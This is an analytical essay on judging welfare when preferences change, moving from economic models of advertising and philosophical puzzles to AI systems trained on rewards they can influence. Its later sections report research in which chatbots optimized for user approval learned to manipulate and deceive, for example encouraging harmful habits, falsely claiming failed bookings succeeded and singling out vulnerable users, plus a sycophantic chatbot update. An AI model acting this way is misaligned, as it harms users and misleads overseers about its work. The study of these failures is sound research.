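The comparison in the last row of the table would be legitimate if one unchanging set of tastes applied to both situations. Two papers from the University of Chicago propose such a set.

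In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), Stigler and Becker assume that people use market goods to produce what they really want, such as prestige, health or the enjoyment of music. If someone buys x caps and A is the amount of advertising, she gets Z = g(A)·x units of style, where g rises with A. If a cap costs p, a unit of style costs her p/g(A). When a campaign doubles g from 1 to 2, a $20 cap provides two units of style instead of one, so the price of a unit falls from $20 to $10. She buys more caps because style has become cheaper, while her taste for style has stayed the same.

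Stigler and Becker add that the advertising makes the household believe, "correctly or incorrectly," that it gets more from the product. If the belief is false, the buyer is paying for style she will not get, and her increased demand does not measure a benefit.

Becker and Murphy (1993), in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, put advertising into a consumer's utility function, U(A, x, y), where A is advertising, x is the advertised good and y is everything else she consumes. Advertising raises the value to her of another unit of x, but she may like or dislike the advertising itself. If she dislikes it, somebody has to compensate her for watching, as television companies do with free programs. They find that a monopolist supplies too little advertising if people like it and it does not raise the price, because the monopolist cannot collect everything that buyers gain. When advertising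 raises the price, there may be too much or too little.

Even with fixed tastes, the +$100.50 in the table may be incomplete. Suppose the campaign also makes people feel shabby, which costs them $300 in total however many caps they buy. The campaign then causes a net loss of $199.50, but sales are the same as they would be without that feeling. The same problem arose with c(θ), the value Ann placed on having certain tastes, because it had no effect on what she bought.

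Quiggin (2006), in *Becker and Murphy on advertising*, similarly argues that advertisements that leave people discontented with what they own complement the product just as well as advertisements that make it more enjoyable. But he thinks the model provides a way to tell the two kinds apart: people will pay to receive an advertisement that is a good, but must be paid or forced to receive one that is a bad. He concludes that most of what we call advertising is a bad.

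His test is useful but imperfect. People may pay to avoid a commercial only because it interrupts a film, and they may not know beforehand how it would change what they want. Becker and Murphy can also accept Quiggin's conclusion about most advertising. They argue that if viewers choose to accept more advertising in return for better programs, and the product's price does not rise, they still gain overall. Bagwell replies that some advertising, such as a poster on a passing bus, is hard to avoid.

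Evidence about purchases could never show that tastes had changed. Suppose a campaign changes someone's utility from u(x; θ₁) to u(x; θ₂). We can define a single function U(A, x), where A is the advertising she sees, that equals the first when there is no campaign and the second when there is one. This function never changes, and it predicts the same purchases. If the effect lasts after the campaign ends, we can let A include every advertisement she has ever seen.

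Stigler and Becker acknowledge that their thesis cannot be proved directly, and they ask readers to judge it by how useful its explanations are. Particular versions of it can fail. In their model, for example, a company gains more from advertising when buyers can easily get the same style or prestige from other products, but an economist might find the opposite. They add that this result may not hold if companies in competitive markets find it harder to make their products stand out. Bagwell warns more generally that such predictions depend on assumptions about functions that nobody can observe.

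Economists can use whichever description is more convenient to predict sales, but when they judge welfare, the choice can turn a loss of $99.50 into a gain of $100.50. An economist who assumes fixed tastes because the assumption improves predictions still needs a separate argument that the gain is real.

### When the adviser is also the advertiser

Suppose someone asks a conversational assistant which coat to buy, and the company that runs the assistant earns a commission on some of the coats. This case is a reason to re-examine several premises of the older debate.

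Hayek argued that no one seller can "deliberately determine" a person's wants, because rival sellers and the example of other people also influence them. When an AI assistant recommends a coat to a shopper, it also affects which rivals she hears about. Her friends' coats are weaker evidence if the same assistant recommended them, and she cannot see what it told her friends. She can still ask a competing assistant, or ask this one for the case against the coat. Experiments can test whether a seller can determine her wants under these conditions, and researchers have begun to run them with advertising in chatbots.

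Dixit and Norman assumed a small change in tastes and one price for everyone. But a conversation might change one person's tastes a great deal, and the seller may be able to set a price for her alone. Suppose a coat costs $80 to make and is worth $60 to her before the conversation and $150 after it, and the seller charges her $140. She has lost $80 by her earlier tastes but gained $10 by her later ones. The coat was worth making only by her later tastes. The two standards nearly agreed about the caps only because the change in tastes was small.

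Bagwell notes that a seller who can target advertising and charge different prices may capture more of the value that its advertising creates. On the complementary view, this brings the amount of advertising closer to the efficient level. But it leaves the buyer with less of the gain.

Becker and Murphy's argument depends on the consumer's consent. A television viewer can usually tell the commercials from the program and can leave the room. If an assistant's sentences are both advice and advertisement, the user cannot refuse the advertising and keep the advice. Her willingness to use the assistant then shows only that the mixture seems worth having, so Quiggin's test no longer works. Clear labels and a paid version without commissions would partly restore the test.

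The commission gives the company a reason to steer a shopper toward a coat that suits her less but pays the company more. She may not notice, since she asked the assistant so that she would not have to compare the coats herself. The informative view may therefore fit this case less well than it seems to, even though an assistant that knows what she needs can match her with a coat better than any billboard could.

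## Comparing a person's welfare before and after their preferences change

The shopper who paid $140 for a coat lost $80 judged by her earlier tastes and gained $10 judged by her later ones. Many changes of taste produce no such conflict. There are four possible cases, depending on whether the person ends up better or worse off by each set of tastes.

| Case | By earlier tastes | By later tastes | Example |
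|---|---|---|---|
| Both approve | Better | Better | Rosa wants to learn Spanish. An AI tutor teaches her, and she comes to love the language more than she expected. |
| Both disapprove | Worse | Worse | A shopping assistant gets Tom interested in watches and sells him one that soon breaks. He had no use for a watch before, and now he wants one that works. |
| Won over | Worse | Better | Dana likes to spend her evenings with friends. After months with a companion chatbot she would rather talk to it, and she rarely sees them. |
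| Regret | Better | Worse | Eli moves to a quiet village, as he had long wanted. His feed then gives him a taste for city life, and he wishes he had stayed in town. |

Almost everyone would agree that Rosa gained and Tom lost, but Dana's and Eli's cases are disputed. Dana's is especially awkward because she was won over, as people are in many changes they are glad of. For example, someone who dreaded the opera might now go every month because an assistant talked her into trying it.

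### Earlier tastes or later tastes

The best argument for judging welfare by people's earlier tastes is that nobody can then get a good result just by changing what people want. A company has to offer people something they already value, whereas if welfare is judged by later tastes, it can do well by giving them wants that are cheap to satisfy.

People also sometimes want to bind their future selves to their present values. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a young Russian who will inherit a great estate and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later begs her to. Someone makes a similar arrangement when she tells an AI assistant to keep her off gambling sites, even if she asks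 for access next month.

People do not leave instructions of this kind about most of their tastes. Parfit also considers a man who wanted above all to be a poet when he was young but no longer does. It is hard to believe that he should write poems now for the sake of his younger self.

Education is an even harder case for this rule. *Preferences as Policy Instrument*, in the magazine Resources, points out that governments already use schools to give children the preferences of good citizens. A six-year-old who would rather play than read may be worse off every day for a year, judged by her earlier tastes. We can make an exception for children, but education can change adults' tastes too.

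The best argument for judging welfare by later preferences is that the person who has them must live with the result and knows what it is like. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned in any other way and also change what they care about. In her best-known example, you have the chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it, love it, and tell you that you cannot understand until you try.

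Your present tastes are a poor guide to whether to become a vampire because you don't know what you would be turning down. Your vampire friends' enthusiasm is not much better as evidence, since it may just be part of being a vampire. A company that asks users of a companion chatbot whether they are glad they started has the same problem. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice ask whether they want to discover what the new life and its preferences would be like. This may help someone decide for herself, but it doesn't tell an economist whether Dana is better off.

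Parfit provides the hardest case for judging welfare by a person's later preferences. In his example, someone injects you with an addictive drug. From then on, you wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose, which you always have to hand. The drug does you no harm and gives you no pleasure. If your life goes better the more of your strong desires are satisfied, the injection has improved it, but hardly anyone would want the injection.

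This example is a weaker objection to Dixit and Norman's use of later tastes, because they used those tastes to judge the outcomes both before and after the campaign. Parfit's own remedy is to ask which whole life a person would prefer instead of adding up her satisfied desires. That works only if the influence hasn't changed her preferences about whole lives.

### Counting only what both sets of tastes support

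Economists often cite John Harsanyi's *Welfare Economics of Variable Tastes* (1953) for a more cautious rule, which counts a change as an improvement only if it is better by both the person's earlier and later tastes. This rule doesn't require anyone to decide which tastes are the right ones. But it doesn't settle the cases of Dana and Eli, which are the ones we needed a rule for. Someone still has to decide what to do about them. The chatbot company may carry on if the law forbids only proven harm, but it must stop if the law demands proof of benefit.

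Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed a more general version in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), which defines welfare directly by choice. Bernheim explains in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2008) that this avoids unverifiable assumptions about the objectives behind people's choices. An analyst first discards the conditions in which people are likely to be misinformed. x is then better than y for someone if, under all the remaining conditions, she never chooses y when x is available.

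*Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) illustrates the method with a man called Simon, who has standing-room tickets for a football match. When he is thinking about his career, he would sell them for €20. When he is thinking about the match, he wants €30, and when he wrongly believes the tickets are for seats, he wants €100. We discard the last figure and conclude that going to the match is worth between €20 and €30 to him. Getting him the tickets for €10 would therefore be good for him, but at €25 the method gives no answer.

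This criterion cannot produce a cycle in which x is better than y, y is better than z, and z is better than x. In such a cycle, someone who had to choose from all three could not choose any of them, because another available option would rule out each one.

The drawback of this consistency is that a single contrary choice removes a ranking. If a company gets Dana to prefer its chatbot to her friends, we lose the grounds for saying that she is worse off, although we haven't shown that she is better off. So the more effectively a company can change tastes, the fewer of its effects we can call harmful by this criterion. We could discard choices made under the chatbot's influence, but we would need a reason, and Dana isn't misinformed about anything. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* suggests refining the rankings with data on people's preferences about their own preferences, which indicate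 the tastes they identify with.

### Preferences as a range

*Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare*, published in Politics, Philosophy & Economics in January, tries to make use of this ambiguity. It is about policies large enough to change how people live, such as carbon taxes and new transport systems.

When an intervention is small, an economist can often choose between someone's conflicting preferences by looking at what else he cares about. If a man training for a marathon eats cake at work and later wishes he had eaten fruit, his preference for fruit fits better with his goals. But a large intervention may change those goals too. In 2007 Ljubljana announced a plan that included closing its center to cars. Many residents protested, but approval was high after the closure. Some residents may only have learned that the shops would survive. The article argues that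 they may also have come to care more about being outdoors and less about getting to work quickly, in which case there is no fixed set of attitudes for choosing between their old and new preferences.

It proposes treating a person's preferences as fuzzy, so that they specify a range of values for an option. Suppose an efficient appliance offers an equal chance of gaining €1,500 or losing €1,000. For someone who counts losses double, it is worth (1,500 − 2,000)/2 = −€250. For someone who counts losses the same as gains, it is worth +€250. If a person counts losses double before a law requires such appliances, but the same as gains afterward, her preferences do not determine whether the law is good for her.

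The article then treats preferences as evidence of what is good for people, and denies that well-being consists of satisfying them. An economist can therefore use other evidence, such as a randomized trial that measures well-being, to reach a verdict within the range. But the government may not impose a policy based on evidence that falls outside the range, so preferences still protect people from paternalism.

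The diagnosis seems right for AI systems that people use all day. A companion chatbot that changes how much Dana values friendship is more like the plan for Ljubljana than like a cake on a cafeteria shelf. I doubt that the remedy applies as well. A company that can create new preferences can also widen the range, and a wide enough range excludes nothing. Any conclusion would then depend almost entirely on the other evidence.

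### Why choices provide no common scale

It would be simpler to ask whether Dana is more satisfied now than she was before. Her choices cannot answer this, because they reveal only how she ranks options at the time. Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, makes the point with a little calculus. Let x be a person's goods, q her tastes and U(x; q) her utility. If both change over time, then

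dU/dt = (∂U/∂x)(dx/dt) + (∂U/∂q)(dq/dt),

adding up over all the goods and all the features of her tastes. The first term holds her tastes fixed and measures whether her goods are getting better by those tastes. Its sign has a clear meaning, because it is positive when her real income rises. The second term measures the effect of the change in tastes, and its size depends on which numbers we happened to assign to each set of tastes. Von Weizsäcker therefore calls the total "economically meaningless."

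Letting Dana choose between her old life and her new one would not necessarily solve this problem, for a reason Bernheim explains. Suppose a man shares a prize equally with his partner because he would feel guilty if he kept it all. He might be happier if somebody else gave him the whole prize, since he would then have nothing to feel guilty about. But we cannot find this out by asking him whether somebody else should do this, because saying yes would make him responsible again. Choosing between two situations is itself a third situation, with its own effects on the person choosing. Dana would also have to choose with either her earlier or her later tastes, and she would prefer whichever life matched them.

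### Averaging across selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like the members of a group, and argues that she should choose the option with the highest weighted average of their utilities. No self has a veto, and a strong preference counts for more than a mild one. He gives some weight even to past selves, because people often benefit from sacrifices that their past selves made.

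In Ann's large-market case, the result of such an average depends on how we scale the scores. Her old bundle (5, 5) scores 5 by both her earlier and later tastes, while her new bundle (2, 8) scores 4 by her earlier tastes and 6.06 by her later ones. With equal weights, the new bundle averages 5.03 and the old one 5. If we instead rescale each set of tastes so that the best bundle she can afford scores 1, the old bundle scores 1 and 0.82, and the new one 0.8 and 1. The old bundle then has the higher average, 0.91 to 0.90. Rescaling changes neither of her rankings, so any argument for one scale over another has to rest on something other than her choices.

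Even with a common scale, averaging across a person's selves can favor whoever changes her values earliest. If a talking toy changes a girl's values when she is ten and she lives to be eighty, the selves with the new values will outnumber the others by seven to one. We could give each self less weight the more an outsider has shaped it, but then we would need to know which influences should count against a self.

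Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, use a similar average to explain how people change their own outlook. In their theory, people adopt worldviews that affect how they judge their experiences. Suppose that someone with worldview w is considering worldview w′, and that a′ is what she would do if she adopted it. She gives the change a score of

λU(w, a′) + (1 − λ)U(w′, a′),

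where λ is the weight on her current worldview. A person with a flexible mindset has a low λ. If we treat Ann's tastes as worldviews, keeping the old ones scores 5 and adopting the new ones scores 4λ + 6.06(1 − λ), so she would change if λ were below about 0.52.

In a simple version with two possible actions and worldviews running from 0 to 1, Bernheim and colleagues prove that a person's best choice of worldview is always one of the two extremes. Which one depends on whether she starts above or below a threshold. If people are like this, an AI system would only have to push someone across the threshold, and she would then choose the other extreme herself.

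The theory describes how people weigh their worldviews but does not establish whether they should weigh them that way. It also assumes that people choose the changes in their own outlook. If a company chose Dana's new tastes for her, the decision did not depend on her λ.

### The tastes she would have had anyway

People's tastes change even when nobody is trying to change them, so it can seem unfair to blame a chatbot for every difference between Dana's earlier and later tastes. Another rule is to judge the result by the tastes she would have now if the chatbot had never influenced her. This allows for the ordinary changes in taste that come with growing up, and it gives a company no credit for satisfying wants it created. Researchers can estimate a system's average effect by comparing its users with a similar group who did not use it.

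They cannot observe what Dana in particular would have wanted. It is also unclear what alternative to the chatbot we should imagine, since she might have used a rival chatbot, watched more television or joined a choir, and each would have affected her tastes differently. If Hayek was right that we learn most of our wants from other people, there are no uninfluenced tastes to use as a baseline.

The hardest case is an influence that prevents something worse. Suppose Sam is becoming a compulsive gambler when an assistant gets him interested in chess. Without the assistant, he would now want to spend his evenings betting and would consider an evening of chess a waste. The rule judges his welfare by those preferences, so it implies that the assistant has harmed him.

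### Approved steps that end badly

Software can change people's tastes a little at a time and make them a new offer after each change. Suppose Carla has 10 units each of two goods, x and y, and her utility is 4x + y. A shopping service offers her 3 units of x in exchange for 2 units of y, and she accepts. The service then changes her tastes so that her utility becomes x + 4y, and offers her 1.5 units of y in exchange for 4 units of x. She accepts again.

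| Tastes | Start (10, 10) | After one trade (13, 8) | After two trades (9, 9.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x + y | 50 | 60 | 45.5 |
| x + 4y | 50 | 45 | 47 |

Carla approved of both trades when she made them, but she now has less of both goods than she started with. The service has kept one unit of x and half a unit of y. Since she would pay something to have more of both, it could even sell her the original bundle back and begin again. Albert and Hahnel's chapter illustrates this kind of problem with a walk on which you can reach any point without ever going uphill, because your path keeps changing the shape of the land.

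Under the rule that requires both sets of tastes to agree, Carla lost overall, because she is worse off by either set. But the rule can't determine whether either trade alone made her better or worse off, because each is a gain by one set of tastes and a loss by the other. A regulator who applied this rule to one transaction at a time would find nothing wrong.

### Adaptive preferences

Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, looks for a condition that makes such circles impossible. He models a person whose tastes depend only on her own past consumption. If she keeps the same bundle for long enough, her tastes settle into the ones it induces. Her preferences are adaptive if, whenever she prefers y to x with the tastes induced by x, she still prefers y to x with the tastes induced by y. For example, if someone with adaptive preferences lives in Berlin but would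 rather live in Paris, she will still prefer Paris after moving there. If we treat Carla's second set of tastes as the result of her first trade, her preferences are not adaptive, because she preferred (13, 8) to (10, 10) before that trade but not after her tastes changed.

Von Weizsäcker calls a series of bundles an improving sequence if the person prefers each bundle to the one before, judging by the tastes that the earlier bundle induced. He proves that if preferences are adaptive and some further conditions hold, no improving sequence can return to its starting point.

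The proof is easy if we can assign numbers so that every bundle scores highest with the tastes it induces. Let q₀ be the tastes induced by bundle x₀, and so on. Then

U(x₀; q₀) < U(x₁; q₀) ≤ U(x₁; q₁) < U(x₂; q₁) ≤ U(x₂; q₂).

Each move to a preferred bundle raises her score, which cannot fall as she gets used to the new bundle. The score keeps rising, so she never returns to x₀.

Without such numbers, the further conditions are essential. Imagine a listener who can have only rock, jazz or folk.

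| After a period of | She ranks first | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Jazz | Rock | Folk |
| Jazz | Folk | Jazz | Rock |
| Folk | Rock | Folk | Jazz |

The listener's preferences are adaptive, because after each switch she still prefers the new music to the music she has just left. But she moves in a circle, from rock to jazz to folk and back to rock, and welcomes every move. To exclude cases like this, von Weizsäcker assumes that preferences vary continuously and that people always prefer more to less. He also assumes a kind of regularity. With two goods, this means that the indifference curves through a given bundle (the bundles a person ranks equal to it) under two different sets of tastes either coincide or meet only at that bundle. With more goods, he also requires that when an improving sequence goes from x to z through a third bundle, a mixture of x and z could replace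 that bundle. The summary of von Weizsäcker (2014), *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, says that sequences avoid circles "if and only if" preferences are adaptive, but the listener's case shows that this is true only under the further conditions.

If improving sequences never run in circles, and if what a person ends up buying at given prices does not depend on the tastes she started with, von Weizsäcker can construct a fixed ranking of bundles. Bundle A ranks above bundle B exactly when an improving sequence leads from B to A. Economists could then use this ranking in place of fixed preferences.

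Adaptive preferences rule out Eli's kind of regret, since anything a person prefers beforehand she also prefers afterward. But she may still come to prefer a change she would have rejected beforehand. Von Weizsäcker observes that the British, the Germans and the Swiss each strongly prefer their own way of financing health care and would not switch. He nevertheless suspects that the three systems occupy different places in the fixed ranking. A country might then reach a better system by small steps even though its people would reject changing to it all at once.

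Von Weizsäcker is optimistic about this. He praises "preference entrepreneurs," with Steve Jobs as his main example, who launch products that most people would have rejected in advance but then buy in large numbers. His optimism rests on what he calls the Improvement Axiom. It holds that people prefer a series of improvements to staying as they are, even though they know their tastes will change along the way, as long as they expect not to end up back where they started.

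He considers this a weak assumption, but Pollak's smoker is a counterexample. The smoker welcomes each increase in smoking and never returns to where he started, so the fixed ranking would place three packs a day above none. He would have rejected that ranking as a nonsmoker.

### Whether changes caused by AI are adaptive

Some AI-shaped preferences probably adapt to what a person consumes. For example, someone may come to like jazz because a music service plays it for her. Von Weizsäcker cites evidence from studies of consumer demand that people form habits of this kind.

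Other people get tired of what they have. Von Weizsäcker calls such preferences "anti-adaptive" and warns that someone might be able to lead a person who has them through a series of apparent improvements, none of them real. Fashion can work like this, if people want legwarmers only until everybody has them. A company that earns money by holding attention with a feed has some reason to keep its users wanting the next thing.

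A more basic difficulty is that in von Weizsäcker's model, tastes change only because of what a person consumes. An AI system can also change them through what it shows or tells her. Suppose it gets someone to want a blue coat and sells it to her. A month later, it gets her to want a green one and offers a trade for a small fee. After another month, it gets her to want the blue one again and charges her to trade back. She is happy with each coat when she gets it and for some time afterward, but she ends up with the coat she started with and has paid for every trade. The theorem doesn't rule out this cycle, because her tastes changed while her coat stayed the same.

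Von Weizsäcker mostly leaves people's influence on one another to later work, though he says that imitating others fits his hypothesis. Dold (2023) objects in *Endogenous preferences* that von Weizsäcker relies too much on competition between such influences and neglects the abilities people need to reflect on their own preferences.

A company could partly test the condition by describing a likely change to its users beforehand, asking whether they would want it, and asking them again after it had happened. If many of those who had wanted the change now wished to go back, their preferences would not be adaptive. The test would detect Eli's case but not Dana's, because she never wanted the change and now has no wish to reverse it.

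## What AI systems do when trained on preferences they can change

The company behind Dana's chatbot may not have planned to turn her against evenings with friends. Engineers often train such systems to earn good ratings or hold attention, and both depend on what users like. Unless the engineers take precautions, this training rewards a system for giving people what they already like, but also for changing their tastes to something easier to supply.

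Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their model builds on reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and comes to favor those that earn higher scores. At each step, the system's action changes the state of the world and earns a score from a "reward function." The system's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and its horizon is the number of steps over which it adds up the scores. In the standard model, the reward function stays the same. In this one, it depends on the person's state of mind, θ, which the system's actions can change along with the state of the world.

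So far we have used θ for tastes. Here it also includes beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how a person evaluates what the system does. Carroll and colleagues would rather not count a change of belief as a change in the reward function, but they point out that current methods of learning what people want don't distinguish the two. For simplicity, we will keep referring to tastes.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

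In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone at each step. Seeing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and a step without them returns him to his original tastes. By his original tastes, a step with conspiracy theories scores −100 and a step without them scores 10. By his tastes as a conspiracy theorist, a step with them scores 100 and a step without them scores −100.

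A recommender system trained on clicks counts each reaction as it happens. Its score for the first exposure therefore depends on Bob's original tastes, and its score for each later exposure depends on his new tastes. Over H steps, showing him conspiracy theories every time earns −100 + 100(H − 1) points, while leaving him alone earns 10H.

| Horizon | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories every time |
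|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

The system leaves Bob's preferences alone when its horizon is one or two steps. With any longer horizon it changes them, because the good reactions later outweigh the bad one at the start.

Bob's tastes change, as Dana's did. Ten steps of conspiracy theories are worth −1,000 by his original tastes and 1,000 by his new ones. The system gets a total of 800 by using his original tastes for the first step and his new ones for the other nine, which is the kind of mixture Dixit and Norman rejected.

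Someone might object that −100 understates how strongly the original Bob opposes becoming a conspiracy theorist. If he knew the system would look ten steps ahead, he could report −1,000 so that changing him would no longer be worthwhile for the system. Carroll and colleagues reply that the later Bob could then raise his own scores to make it worthwhile again, and neither would ever have a reason to stop.

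They also give a second example with identical numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged while she is tired, but once she is energized, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired again. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone. But a rule based only on the scores and how actions change them must treat the two cases alike, so whatever makes one influence acceptable and the other objectionable must come from outside the model.

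### A change that both sets of tastes reject

Maximizing reactions as they happen can also lead to results that are bad by everyone's standards. In another of the paper's examples, a system can influence a person or leave her alone, with these scores for each step:

| | Leave her alone | Influence her |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier tastes | 5 | 0 |
| Later tastes | 25 | 20 |

Both her earlier and later tastes rank being left alone above being influenced. The system earns 50 if it leaves her alone for all ten steps, but 0 + (8 × 20) + 25 = 185 if it influences her for nine steps and leaves her alone for the last one. By her earlier tastes, the second plan is worth 5, compared with 50 for leaving her alone throughout. By her later tastes, it is worth 205, compared with 250.

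The system changes her because her later self scores everything higher, and the total counts both selves' points equally. For the same reason, a feed that maximizes clicks could get more clicks by turning its users into people who click on everything, even if, both before and after the change, they would rather not be like that.

### Eight possible objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers could give a system. The table shows how each would affect Bob if he started with his original tastes, unless otherwise noted.

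| Objective | What the system aims for | What happens to Bob | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The highest total, scoring each step by the person's tastes at that step | It changes him if the horizon is longer than two steps | It rewards creating tastes that give high scores |
| Final reward | The highest total by the tastes the person ends up with | It changes him, even with a horizon of one step | It ignores any objections the person had earlier |
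| Initial reward | The highest total by the tastes the person starts with | It leaves him alone, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist it keeps him one | It can lock tastes in, or leave the person unhappy later |
| Natural-shifts reward | The highest total by the tastes the person would have had at each step without the system | It leaves him alone | It cannot help the person develop better tastes than that, and may still change them |
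| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but only if tastes develop as they would have without the system | It leaves him alone | It rules out good influence along with bad |
| Myopic reward | The highest score for the current step by current tastes | It leaves him alone, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist it keeps him one | It ignores delayed harm and makes the system less capable |
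| Privileged reward | The highest total by one set of tastes that the designers select | It depends on which tastes they select | Someone has to choose the right tastes, and the system may still change them |
| ParetoUD | A plan that every possible set of tastes rates at least as high as inaction, and that no other such plan improves on | It leaves him alone | It may permit only inaction |

Existing systems resemble some of these. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximize clicks come closest to real-time reward. Chatbots are usually trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare finished answers and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. Carroll and colleagues liken this to final reward, because the judgment comes after the answer has had its effect. A single exposure makes Bob approve of it in retrospect, and a chatbot can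 similarly be rewarded for flattering its judges or hiding information from them.

These matches depend on simplifying assumptions. For example, the raters who compare a chatbot's answers are often not its users, in which case training rewards influence over the raters.

### When the system serves the original tastes

Initial reward, which counts only the tastes a person started with, can give a system an incentive to keep those tastes from changing, even though it seems to remove any incentive to change them. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he loses interest, it will draw him back in, because he would have approved of that at the start. Asking him again every month what he wants may not help, since the system will have kept him a conspiracy theorist in the meantime.

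A system can also lock tastes in by preventing someone from discovering anything new. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot helping a person in the cooking game *Overcooked*. He cares about the score and likes delivering finished soups, but he comes to enjoy any task more by doing it. A robot that serves his initial tastes would stop him from putting an onion in a pot, in case he started to like it. A robot maximizing real-time reward would instead block the plates until he switched to onions. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so he would have more to enjoy if he liked handling onions.

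Even an AI assistant that serves someone's initial tastes can change those tastes. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though being one would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but an assistant could motivate him to, and by his initial tastes that is the best thing it can do. Once he becomes a poet he hates it, and by his new tastes every further step scores −10. The assistant keeps encouraging him because only his original ambition counts toward its reward. Natural-shifts reward has the same result, since Derek would have kept his ambition if the assistant had left him alone.

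### When every possible self must approve

ParetoUD ("UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability") extends Harsanyi's rule from earlier and later tastes to every set of tastes the system could bring about. It works well when those tastes disagree only to a limited extent. In one example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but both think that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career.

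Bob's two sets of tastes have no such common ground, so the rule only allows the system to leave him alone. Tastes that the system could create but never does can also rule out an action, so the more ways a system has of changing people, the less the rule allows it to do. Suppose Rosa's AI tutor could make her hate Spanish. If she would then object to the lessons, the tutor may not teach her, even if it has no intention of putting her off.

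Carroll and colleagues accept that ParetoUD is very cautious. If it permits only inaction, they suggest asking whether anyone should build the system. That seems sensible for a feed of conspiracy theories, but less so for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, which people use partly because they want to change.

### Why neither long nor short horizons are safe

Bob's example suggests that a system becomes more likely to change people's tastes as it plans further ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for real-time reward. Their theorem covers finite settings with no randomness in which a person can have two sets of tastes and the change from one to the other is permanent. If the system can earn a higher average score per step after the change, judged by the new tastes, than it ever could by leaving the old tastes in place, then every optimal policy changes the person's tastes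 when the horizon is long enough.

This is because the system loses a fixed number of points by changing someone, while the benefit grows with every step. If it loses 1,000 points making the change and then earns one extra point per step, it makes up the loss after 1,000 steps. The theorem holds even if the person is no better off by any standard, as long as the new tastes give higher scores.

A system that looks only one step ahead can't carry out a ten-step plan or trade a bad reaction now for better ones later, which might be a reason to keep horizons short. But it also can't take account of harm that arrives later. Clickbait is the standard example. Suppose an honest headline scores 5, while a misleading one scores 7 but makes the reader lose trust in the site, so that every later headline scores 2. With a one-step horizon, the system chooses the misleading headline, because 7 is more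 than 5. With a two-step horizon, it starts with the honest one, because 5 + 5 is more than 7 + 2.

According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They warn that a longer horizon might let a system learn to make its users addicted, which takes longer to produce a reward. Before choosing a horizon, a designer would have to know which kinds of influence are possible and how long each takes to produce a reward. There may be no horizon that avoids all of them.

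It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is optimizing. In 2016 YouTube chose each video partly by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session, including any videos that followed. If engineers repeatedly retrain such a system on the results of its own choices, it can gradually reach the same policy as a system that plans ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove this for accurate predictions and stable conditions, and note that real services may not meet either requirement.

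### Results with simulated users

These examples are all theoretical, and they assume that the system already knows how its actions change people. Carroll and three co-authors had earlier tested whether software could learn this from data, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They simulated users whose tastes changed in response to recommendations, and trained a model to infer those tastes and predict how they would shift. They then compared recommenders that only maximized engagement with others that were also penalized for moving tastes away from a "safe" path. One version of the safe path was the tastes users started with, and another was the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

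The penalized recommenders stayed significantly closer to the safe paths, whether they optimized one step ahead or many. Ranking the recommenders by the model's estimates also gave the same order as ranking them by the simulated users' true tastes. This suggests that a company could check a recommender for unwanted influence before releasing it. But the researchers could confirm the estimates only because they had set the users' tastes themselves. With real people, they could check whether the model predicted clicks, but inferring tastes from clicks requires an assumption about how people choose.

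Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots to earn approval from users simulated by other language models. The chatbots reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. For example, a therapy chatbot encouraged users' harmful habits, and a booking assistant claimed to have made bookings that had failed.

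Even when only 2 percent of the simulated users were vulnerable to these methods, the chatbots learned to identify them and behaved well toward everyone else. An average rating across all users, or a test on typical ones, could miss the problem. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter out bad answers during training, helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes making the manipulation subtler.

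These experiments show that ordinary training can produce manipulative strategies even when no one asks for them. They are weaker evidence that AI systems change users' tastes. A simulated user who rewards a chatbot for encouraging his drug habit may have wanted encouragement from the start, so the chatbot may have exploited his tastes without changing them. The designers of simulated users also determine how easily those users are influenced, so we cannot infer from the results how many real people would respond the same way.

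### Results with real users

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of releasing it. The update flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened another signal that kept flattery in check.

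This fits the prediction that rewarding software for approval will make it seek approval by any available means. It isn't a controlled test, because OpenAI had made several changes at once. We know that the training changed the chatbot, but OpenAI didn't measure whether the chatbot changed what its users wanted.

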